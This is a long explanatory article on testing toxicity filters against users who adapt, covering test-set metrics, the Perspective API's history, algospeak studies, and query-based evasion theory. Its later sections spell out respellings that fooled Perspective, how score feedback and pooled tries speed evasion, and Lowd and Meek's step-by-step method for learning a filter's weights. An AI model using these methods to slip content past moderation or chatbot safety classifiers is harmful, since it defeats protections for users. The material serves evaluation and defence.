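# Testing toxicity filters against users who adapt: fixed test collections and perturbation coverage

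## What does a toxicity filter do, and what does a fixed test collection measure?

A toxicity filter is a program that scores text for abuse and acts on text that scores above a threshold. News sites use these filters on reader comments, forums use them on posts and chat, and chatbot companies use them on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Much of the research takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a unit within Google. Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

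Developers usually judge a filter on a fixed test collection, a set of labelled examples chosen before the test and not changed in response to the filter. But a user who wants an insult to get through can reword it, check whether the filter blocks it, and try again. A filter may therefore do very well on the collection and still miss much of what that user ends up writing.

### From a score to an action

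A toxicity filter is a function f that takes a text x and returns a number f(x), usually between 0 and 1. The site's operator picks a threshold t, and the software acts when f(x) is above t. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, built a product that does this using scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity filter. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* gives 0.8 as the default threshold. If a comment scores above 0.8, the software warns its writer, who may revise it. If the revised version scores below 0.8, it appears on the page. Otherwise, a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

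The same score can lead to different actions. Disqus' *Detect and manage toxic content with the Toxicity Mod Filter* describes a product, also built on Perspective, that tags comments in the moderators' panel. Sites can also choose the threshold t, and a lower t catches more abuse but flags more harmless messages. When a user asked about a threshold of 0.7, Unitary, the company behind the open-source classifier Detoxify, called it a good starting point and said the right value depends on which kind of error a site can better tolerate.

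Filters differ most in how they compute f. The simplest method is a word list, where f is 1 if the message contains a listed word or pattern and 0 if it does not. Reddit's Automod works this way, and The Coral Project's *Toxic avenging* mentions lists of banned and suspect words that ran alongside the scored filter. Developers train a classifier on many messages that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores fit the labels. A new message then scores high if it resembles those labelled toxic. Discourse, a maker of forum software, offers classifiers that flag posts and chat messages when the score in some category passes the threshold.

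More recently, operators have begun to use large language models as judges. The operator writes a rule in ordinary words, and the model checks each message against it. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Reddit had added such a system, which assesses whether a post matches the "intent" of a community's rule. Volunteer moderators still write the rules and decide what happens when a post breaks one.

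Services for screening chatbots return the same kind of score as the older comment filters. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* gives each input or response a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every category of harm. AWS's *Score definitions* allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 have the same effect.

### Recall, false positives and accuracy

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are toxic. A filter flags 80 of the toxic messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of toxic messages it catches, is 80/100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 45/900, or 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it gets right, is (80 + 855)/1,000, or 93.5%.

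Accuracy is the least informative of these figures, because it depends heavily on the mix of messages. If p is the share of toxic messages in the set, then

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

A program that never flags anything has a recall of zero, yet its accuracy on this set is 90% because it gets the 900 harmless messages right. Testers often remove this advantage by using a balanced set, half toxic and half harmless. A program that ignores the text flags the same share q of both halves, on average, so its accuracy is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which equals one half for any q. Chance accuracy on a balanced set is therefore 50%, whether the program tosses a coin, flags everything or flags nothing.

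| Program | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy, 100 toxic in 1,000 | Accuracy, 500 toxic in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example filter | 80% | 5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### How a fixed collection comes about

To make a collection, researchers gather texts, label them, split them, and score a filter on the part it has not trained on. The best-documented case uses comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) worked out how to do this for personal attacks, starting from 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015.

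The researchers first drew a random sample of 37,611 comments, but only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train a classifier. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten crowd workers, who had all passed a short test, labelled each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then split the comments at random in a 3:1:1 ratio for training, tuning and testing the classifiers.

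Their best classifier achieved an area under the ROC curve of 96.59% on the tuning part of the data. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold. They estimated that the classifier was about as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

*Wikipedia Talk Labels* applied crowd labelling to toxicity in general, again on more than 100,000 comments. In 2018 Jigsaw released a larger set for a public competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The copy that TensorFlow distributes has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, with labels for toxicity and for five subtypes such as threat and insult. Each label records a majority vote, so a comment that six raters in ten found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten found toxic. Wulczyn and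 colleagues had found that classifiers trained on the fraction of raters who chose a label predicted even the majority vote better than classifiers trained on the majority vote itself.

A good result on the Jigsaw data thus means agreement with the majority of a crowd about comments from one website. It may not carry over to live traffic, because the makers of such collections seek out abuse, so abuse is more common in them. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9% of their random sample. At that rate, 1,000 comments would contain nine attacks. Even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the example filter above would catch about seven of them and flag about fifty harmless comments.

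### Perturbations and perturbation families

A perturbation is a change to a toxic text that leaves its meaning clear to a human reader but may lower the filter's score. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) give a mild character-level example, replacing the h in "shut up" with an asterisk. Their example of a word-level change is "duck", an ordinary word that can stand in for a profanity. In a sentence-level change, the abusive words may stay as they are while the text around them changes. Kurita and colleagues diluted the abusive words by repeating harmless stretches of a message, so that a complaint ending "is on it" came to end "is on it is on it".

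A perturbation family is all the edits that one rule can make. For example, the rule "swap two neighbouring letters" turns "idiot" into "diiot", "iidot", "idoit" or "idito", and it produces a similar handful of misspellings for every other insult. A test collection that contains "idoit" checks one member of this family.

People have to judge whether an edit leaves the meaning clear. Kurita and colleagues sampled 200 comments, half of them toxic, and collected 800 ratings from ten participants, none of whom rated both versions of the same comment. Raters found the original more toxic than the edited version 14% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The panel was small, but the result supports the claim that the edited comments were still abusive.

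Suppose the writers of the 100 toxic messages in the earlier example reword them, and the filter then catches 40 instead of 80. Recall halves, but accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 89.5%, which is still worse than flagging nothing. The attack success rate, the share of perturbed toxic texts that the filter passes as harmless, is 60%. Rewording does not explain all of those misses, because the filter missed 20 messages before anyone edited them. Careful testers therefore report the miss rate both before and after rewording.

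The Jigsaw comments contain many odd spellings. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers working on short runs of characters beat those working on whole words, and suspected that the character-based ones were better at handling the variant spellings common in expletives. But Kurita and colleagues point out that no toxicity filter was running when people wrote these comments, so the writers had no reason to disguise words to get past one.

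### What the person typing can see

How much a user can learn about a filter depends on what they see after each message. For years the most informative feedback was a score, which Jigsaw offered through a box on Perspective's home page where anyone could type a sentence and see its toxicity as a percentage. The Coral Project's software showed commenters a warning and showed the score only to moderators. On other sites, a comment is removed or never appears, and the writer has to infer why. If a site only tags comments for its moderators, as the Disqus product does, the writer may get no feedback.

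A query is a submission whose result the user can see, and designers can limit how many queries a user gets. The Coral Project allowed one rewording per comment "to make the system harder to game". An animation in its announcement showed the software holding a comment for review even though the user had put full stops inside a swear word. According to the announcement, the evasions in a 2017 University of Washington experiment no longer seemed to work.

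### Perspective and the research that depended on it

Researchers have studied Perspective more than any other toxicity filter. Google and Jigsaw launched it on 23 February 2017 (Engadget, *Alphabet fights toxic comments with machine learning*, 2017). It had been trained on hundreds of thousands of comments labeled by human reviewers (Google, *When computers learn to swear*). Google had been testing a version with *The New York Times*, whose moderators were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day and could open only about a tenth of articles to comment. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day.

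The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI that have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. A reply on the Discourse forum about its Perspective plugin said that customers were already using language-model triage instead.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues first posted their survey, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, in April 2026. They found 241 papers that use or study the Perspective filter. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective, and 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discourse and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

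Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a changelog and without letting users stay on an older version, so papers that used it to measure toxicity at different times might not be comparable. Hartmann and colleagues accept that the model needed updating, since slurs and coded language change, but object that users could not tell when it had been updated. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. Retraining also complicates tests of evasion, because if an edit gets past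 the filter one year and fails the next, the filter may have become more robust in general, or its developers may have trained it on that edit, and an outsider with only the scores cannot easily tell which.

The scores were also hard to interpret. Perspective's home page described the score as the likelihood that someone would perceive the text as toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being toxic on such a set, the odds would be 4 to 1. Where one message in a hundred is toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%. Researchers nonetheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

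Some of those labels went into new test collections, and Perspective then scored systems trained on them. This circularity matters for testing evasion because an insult that Perspective missed was labeled harmless in such a collection, so a better filter would score lower for catching it.

Hartmann and colleagues caution that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their filters, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody could inspect. They also do not think the alternatives have solved these problems. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change while the service keeps the same name. Guard models such as Llama Guard, which are language models for screening chatbots, take their definition of harm from a written prompt, and operators track versions of those prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked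 versions of its models.

The survey comes with a public archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare a new filter with Perspective on those texts, but the archive has no scores for spellings that nobody submitted before Perspective shut down.

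## How do people change their wording when a platform filters it?

People keep inventing new spellings and code words to get past moderation software. Such wording is usually called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". An April 2022 *Washington Post* article, quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak*, described it as code words that people adopt to keep platforms from removing their posts or showing them to fewer users. One of its examples is "unalive" for "dead".

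People changed their wording to avoid filters before the practice had a name. Some of this wording hides abuse, but much of it comes from people who are discussing health, sex, suicide or politics and fear that a filter will wrongly flag what they write.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

By May 2012 Instagram had announced plans to limit posts that promote eating disorders. It blocked searches for some hashtags and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examines the aftermath in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had replaced the moderated hashtags with misspelled ones, and the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. The communities that used them showed 15–30% more participation and support, and their posts contained more talk of self-harm.

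Moderation did not disperse these communities, but the study does not show that it made them more intense. The members who bothered to learn the new spellings may already have been the most committed.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, a follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that spelling variation became more frequent over time. The title illustrates the drift, with one letter changed in the second hashtag and another added in the third. They also treat unusual spelling as a way for a community to build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so a member may keep using a variant for reasons that have little to do with the filter.

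Hashtags are unusually easy to study because the researchers knew which words Instagram had moderated and could look for near-copies of them. Someone studying insults in ordinary comments rarely has a list of moderated words to start from.

### Coded wording on TikTok

In 2022 another research team asked people what they were thinking when they changed their wording, which is hard to tell from hashtag counts. The researchers compiled 70 coded terms from news articles and social media posts, searched TikTok for each one, and wrote to 198 people whose videos used them. Nineteen agreed to an interview. They were 19 to 32 years old and had 14,000 to 554,000 followers. Their subjects included sex education, autism, books and comedy, and the team regarded their videos as harmless.

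Nine of the 19 creators described learning by trial and error what they could post. Others read TikTok's guidelines or watched what other creators did. Most concluded that the software looked for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, so they disguised the written word and often said the real one aloud. Seven suspected that TikTok also scanned the audio, and one of them whispered sensitive words. A creator who made educational videos about sexual assault said TikTok had removed one for harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it, while videos with the word partly disguised stayed up.

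Fourteen participants thought algospeak worked, and one estimated its success rate at 90%. Twelve had noticed TikTok starting to detect coded terms over time. Several found that a newly coined word worked better than a respelling. By one account, people moved from "s3x" to "seggs" because TikTok could now detect "s3x".

These are impressions, since nobody in the study posted the same video in both wordings and compared the results. But when the researchers searched for the 70 terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the guidelines or a crisis helpline. TikTok had evidently connected at least those three with their meanings.

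### How a variant becomes a convention

People start changing their wording when a platform moderates a term, or when they believe it does. On the gaming platform Roblox, users can see the filtering because the chat filter replaces blocked text with hash marks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives examples of users who saw their words masked and sent them again in another spelling. One user kept the sentence, added a stray full stop and respelled the swear word. Because the masking and the new spelling occur in the same conversation, they are better evidence that the user meant to evade the filter than a misspelling found on its own. The examples don't show how common this behaviour is.

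Many variants may appear at this stage, but a variant is useful only if readers can still understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off between disguise and readability. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised roughly 10% to 50% of the words in each, using seven strategies from a taxonomy of the TikTok interviewers' examples, which produced 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the disguised words.

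For GPT-4o-mini, for example, replacing about 2.7 words with code words was enough for half the sentences to pass as acceptable, while paraphrasing took 4.4 words. When the researchers misspelled words instead, the model still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the highest level of disguise. But code words were also the hardest to understand without help. With a single code word, the model could recover the original in only 40% of cases, whereas it could reconstruct most misspelled words at every level.

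GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, and a model's reconstruction is a rough substitute for human understanding. Fillies and colleagues expect the balance to depend on what the writer and reader already share. A close community can keep using a code that outsiders would not understand.

People who publish for strangers, by contrast, disguise a word's spelling rather than replace it with a euphemism. Erika Marzano, audience development manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, explained in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language or group. The comedian Alex Pearlman did try a euphemism, calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein. But he told BBC News in *The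 words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that much of the audience won't know who such a phrase refers to.

A few variants spread until people use them even when they aren't trying to avoid a filter. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), a linguistic study of TikTok by Calhoun and Fawcett, found coded wording used as wordplay, social commentary or a sign of political allegiance in contexts where removal was unlikely. In *We are going to kill “unalive”* (2026), the blogger Anil Dash recounts hearing people say "unalived" out loud.

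Popularity also makes a term easier for the platform to find. One TikTok interviewee expected the platform to eventually treat well-known coinages like the words they had replaced. Other interviewees had already switched to emojis and gestures. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same shift in videos that promote eating disorders, whose creators replace banned terms with altered spellings and then with images and sounds that only insiders recognise. A text-only filter cannot score those images and sounds.

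Filtering may not always start this cycle, because people can adapt only to filtering that they notice or suspect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering offensive content changed how visible it was but not how users behaved.

### Abusive users and users who fear wrongful removal

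*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxic posts in fan communities for otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, nearly 40% of the toxic passages used some form of variation. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.49% of toxic passages, substitutions by sound or appearance for 5.03%, and emojis for 1.79%. It also identified about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic terms that were missing from standard word lists.

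Posts with such wording drew an average of 26.76 comments, against 8.37 for directly toxic posts. The researchers concluded that moderation disproportionately misses the toxic posts that most people see. That may be right, but if Weibo removes direct insults sooner, those posts have less time to collect comments. Most of the variation was slang, which fans may use because that is how they normally talk. A filter will have trouble with an unfamiliar insult whether or not the writer meant to evade it, so the 40% is a better guide to what filters face than to how many people try to evade them.

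*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports a lower figure for the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. The researchers examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' recommendation feeds and found coded terms in the titles, captions, on-screen text or speech of 11.05% of them. They sorted the terms into 13 types. They call the share a conservative lower bound because it counts only the codes they recognised. It also covers harmful videos in general, many of which may not insult anyone.

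No comparable count exists for people who disguise harmless posts. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about the TikTok language study, a question about whose content is removed most drew the answer that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices. Many of the study's examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators, who had been among the most vocal about suppression. Some creators also avoid mentioning related subjects, such as violence, race or mental health, "just in case", according to *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*.

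These groups share a vocabulary. For example, "unalive" can appear in a threat or in a post about preventing suicide. If developers train the filter to treat the word as a sign of abuse, it may catch more of the threats but also wrongly flag more of the prevention posts. The people who write those prevention posts then have a reason to find another word.

Disguised wording also affects readers who use their own filters. Dash, who supports content warnings and tools for avoiding distressing subjects, points out that misspellings and euphemisms get past those tools.

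### The dispute over whether the feared filters exist

The large platforms deny that they suppress posts for containing particular words. A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. Many creators don't believe them. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book on algospeak, told Reuters in 2025 that TikTok suppresses the word "kill".

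The companies' past conduct gives people reason to suspect hidden moderation. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025. BBC News recounts both cases, which concern types of people or subjects rather than particular words. They make hidden moderation plausible in general, but do not show that any platform buries a post for saying "killed".

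In at least one case, people seem to have changed their wording to avoid a filter that didn't exist. When protests against immigration raids broke out in August 2025, thousands of users described them as a "music festival" in Los Angeles. Aleksic, who thinks TikTok does suppress "kill", saw no evidence that platforms were hiding news of the protests. He argued that the code attracted viewers because they enjoyed being in on the joke. Videos that used the code then outperformed plainly worded ones, and people took the difference as proof of censorship.

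The argument resumed in January 2026, when TikTok's US business changed owners and users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of immigration enforcement. TikTok blamed technical faults, and the Daily Dot (2026) acknowledged that they might be responsible. Ioana Literat, who studies TikTok at Columbia University's Teachers College, told Ars Technica that users' fears were justified and that "bugs" were not a sufficient explanation.

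Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested the broader suspicion with hourly view counts. They followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They found no moderate or large suppression on any of the topics. Pooling all 556,946 observations did produce an apparent gap in reach, with a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but they traced this gap to artefacts of the analysis. Each video supplied about 200 observations on average, and repeated readings of one video are not independent evidence.

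That is the best evidence here against sweeping political suppression, though it does not rule out small effects. It compares videos by topic and side, so it cannot show whether TikTok penalises a particular word.

Companies and users may partly mean different things when they disagree about banned words. A company can truthfully deny having a list of banned words while running a classifier whose score rises when certain words appear. TikTok's Adam Presser, quoted by Zeteo (2026), said that users may call themselves proud Zionists, but that the platform treats "Zionist" as hate speech when someone uses it to degrade another person. Such a rule depends on both the word and the rest of the sentence, but a user whose sentence the software misclassifies will probably blame the word.

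Dash does not settle how much of the feared censorship is real. He urges people to post in plain language and see what platforms restrict, and he suggests that some will find they had been obeying limits that did not exist.

### Why a changed spelling is hard to explain

An altered spelling in a collected post doesn't show why its author used it. The author may have wanted to evade a filter, copied a friend, made a joke or mistyped. Interviews help identify motives, but the TikTok study recruited people through their use of coded terms, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied. The study was therefore unlikely to include creators who had never used algospeak or who had tried it and given up.

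It is even harder to know whether the new wording helped. One interviewee said that TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and let it through on the eleventh, and that the video had needed a lot of algospeak. The wording may have been the reason, but the time of posting had also changed, and a different moderator or a newer version of the software may have assessed the last attempt. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a political creator who took part in the "music festival" posts, told BBC News that she had "no clue" whether the code had helped.

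To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to post matched versions of many messages, assign the wording at random and compare what happened to them. A tester with access to the filter can score both versions instead. The field studies are useful for finding out what wording people actually adopt.

### Wording that changes after the collection is made

For a tester, the motive behind a new insult matters less than its date. Suppose a share s of today's toxic messages uses wording that arose after someone assembled the test collection. If the filter catches a share r₁ of messages in the old wording and r₂ of those in the new, then

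recall today = (1 − s) × r₁ + s × r₂.

Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic messages that use the old wording and 30% of those that use the new. Its recall is 70% when a fifth of toxic messages use the new wording, and 60% when two fifths do. Recall measured on the fixed collection stays at 80% because the collection contains only the old wording.

Labels can also go out of date. The paper on eating-disorder videos describes words and images that were innocuous until a cultural event gave them a new meaning. A text that raters correctly marked harmless in 2018 might read as an insult today. A better filter would then flag it and lose points, as can also happen with labels taken from Perspective's scores.

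*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* proposes updating its list of toxic slang every week. Software would pull frequent new terms from the forums, a language model would judge how each is used in context, and people would review the candidates. A tester could use the same procedure to add recent examples to a test collection, recording when each term first appeared so that results on old and new wording can be reported separately. Because the procedure only finds frequent terms, it will miss a spelling that one person invents for a single message.

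## How does repeated probing find a filter's gaps, and how many tries does it take?

A person can use trial and error to invent a spelling for a single message. Electrical engineers at the University of Washington tested Perspective this way in February 2017, the day after its demonstration page opened to the public.

### The 2017 test of Perspective

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, started with nine abusive phrases that Perspective's website offered as samples. They could see only the scores, not the model or its training data. They altered the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting full stops or spaces. Separately, they put "not" in front of the insults to see whether the score would change with the meaning.

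| Phrase | Original | Insult respelled | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on climate change ending "you're an idiot" | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 2% ("st.upid") | 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| Mean of all nine phrases | 85% | 14% | 76% |

Across the nine phrases, Perspective gave the respelled versions toxicity scores between 2% and 20%, and the negated ones between 65% and 84%. Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, because a threshold low enough to catch "stuipd" would also have flagged "It's not stupid and wrong".

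Not every edit worked. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, and it handled randomly altered insults fairly well. The researchers did not report how many queries they needed, and nine phrases are not enough to estimate what share of all edits would have got through. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) came closer to measuring that by applying human-written misspellings at random. Perspective's precision, the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of a sentence was changed and to 0.82 when half was. The two studies use different measures, but both suggest that someone who uses the score to choose edits does much better than someone who misspells words at random.

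Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that if a respelling lowered the score of one phrase, it was likely to lower the scores of others. A user could therefore compile what they called a dictionary of edits, and would have to search for a respelling only once for each word rather than once for each message.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Perspective's project manager, CJ Adams, welcomed the study and agreed that the model could only detect patterns similar to toxic examples it had already seen. The Coral Project soon reported that the misspellings no longer seemed to work, but the problem with negation lasted longer. In *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), Alexiou and Mertoguno rescored the climate comment with "not" before "idiot" and got a toxicity score of 80%. They probably ran their tests around 2022, since their web references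 date from April of that year. They also inserted "not" before the toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's test data, and Perspective rated only about 0.3% of the results as non-toxic. That figure overstates the fault, because some of the comments contained other insults that they had not negated.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p be the share of variants of a message that slip through the filter. If a user makes k tries and each is independent of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

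1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Share of variants that pass (p) | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The same formula limits what a tester can conclude when a filter misses nothing. Suppose a tester submits 300 perturbed messages and the filter catches them all. If p were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1%, and at 1% a user with 100 tries would usually succeed. To show that such a user has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need a bound of about 0.05%, which takes about 5,800 messages without a miss. Both bounds hold only if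 the test messages resemble the variants that users will try.

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose that for one message in ten, 10% of variants get past the filter, while the filter catches every variant of the other nine. The average p is again 1%, but after 100 tries only about 10% of users succeed, rather than 63%. Whenever p differs between messages, the formula with the average p overstates the chance of success. A user can reduce the correlation between tries by switching to a different perturbation family instead of trying more edits of the same kind.

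Avoiding repeats also helps the user. If exactly one of 100 variants passes the filter, a user who never submits the same variant twice is certain to find it within 100 tries.

Learning between tries can matter much more. Suppose a user's chance of success starts at 1% per try and doubles after every ten tries because the user notices what works. This user has a 79% chance of succeeding within 40 tries, compared with 33% for a user whose chance stays at 1%. Scores make learning easier because they show progress before the message passes. Suppose a message contains three insults, each with ten possible respellings of which only one works, and the filter blocks the message until all three are right. A user who sees only that the message was blocked may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If the user also sees a score that drops with each correct choice, 30 tries are enough.

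Users can also pool their tries. When p is 0.1%, a person who makes ten tries has about a 1% chance of success. If 100 people make ten tries each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The others can then copy the successful spelling, as people copied the misspelled hashtags on Instagram.

### Lowd and Meek's theory

The formula treats each try as an independent random draw. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied how much a more systematic user could learn from a filter that returns only "blocked" or "passed". The paper focused on spam filters, but its definitions apply to any filter that turns a message into a list of features, such as which words it contains.

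The user has a preferred message y, which the filter blocks, and wants to send something as close to it as possible. Lowd and Meek measure closeness with a cost function,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message x, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. For a spammer, removing the name of the product costs more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is simply the number of changes. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes.

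The user starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can then submit any combination of features to see whether the filter blocks it. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the user can always find a lowest-cost passing message in a number of queries that grows only polynomially (n² or n³, for instance, rather than 2ⁿ) with the number of features n and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the starting messages. They also define a looser version, in which the user finds a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

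Some filters are not learnable even in the looser sense. If a filter passes only two messages and the user starts with the worse one, only a lucky guess or an exhaustive search will find the other. Lowd and Meek's positive results are for linear filters, which add up a weight wᵢ for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way.

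When the features are continuous, meaning that they can take any numerical value, the user can learn the weights almost exactly:

1. Start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the passing message. At some point the filter's decision flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a weight other than zero. This takes at most n queries.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits just below the threshold.
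3. From there, change each of the other features in turn until the decision flips. The size of the change needed reveals that feature's weight relative to the first.
4. Return to the preferred message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

For any margin ε the user chooses, the result costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

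When the features are Boolean, each word is either present or absent, so the user can't approach the threshold gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But if all changes count equally, a user who doesn't know the weights can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of queries.

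### A worked example with four words

Suppose a filter checks for four words, A, B, C and D, with weights of 5, 2, −1 and −2. It adds the weights of the words present and blocks the message if the total is above 3. A user wants to send a message containing A and B, which totals 7. Respelling a word so that the filter no longer matches it is treated as removing it, and each removal or addition counts as one change.

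The user also has a harmless message containing C and D, which passes the filter. It is four changes away from the preferred message because it lacks A and B and adds C and D. Lowd and Meek's method undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each step that still passes. When undoing any single change would get the message blocked, the method tries replacing two changes with one different change.

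| Query | Words in the message | Total (hidden from the user) | Result | Changes from "A B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | A B | 7 | blocked | 0 |
| Known at the start | C D | −3 | passed | 4 |
| 1. Put A back | A C D | 2 | passed | 3 |
| 2. Put B back | A B C D | 4 | blocked | 2 |
| 3. Take C out | A D | 3 | passed | 2 |
| 4. Take D out | A | 5 | blocked | 1 |
| 5. Replace both remaining changes by adding C | A B C | 6 | blocked | 1 |
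| 6. Replace both remaining changes by removing A | B | 2 | passed | 1 |

After six queries, the user knows that disguising A is enough, but not the size of any weight, the threshold, or even whether C makes a message more or less likely to be blocked.

Real filters have many more features. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which gave almost 290,000 Boolean features. They let a simulated spammer change only words from lists that an outsider might guess. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 with a list of 1,000 random words to 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary. The worst run took nearly 6.5 million. Half of the messages that got past the filter used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed, and none used over 50% more.

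These figures exclude runs that never got started because changing words in the message body never flipped the filter's decision, which happened in 16.3% of runs against one kind of filter and 27.6% against the other. A program can submit 9,000 comments, though no one would type that many by hand. Lowd and Meek also designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

### From linear to convex filters

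A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or passed messages form a convex set. Linear filters qualify because a flat boundary leaves a convex set on each side. Some anomaly detectors also qualify because they accept whatever falls inside a sphere.

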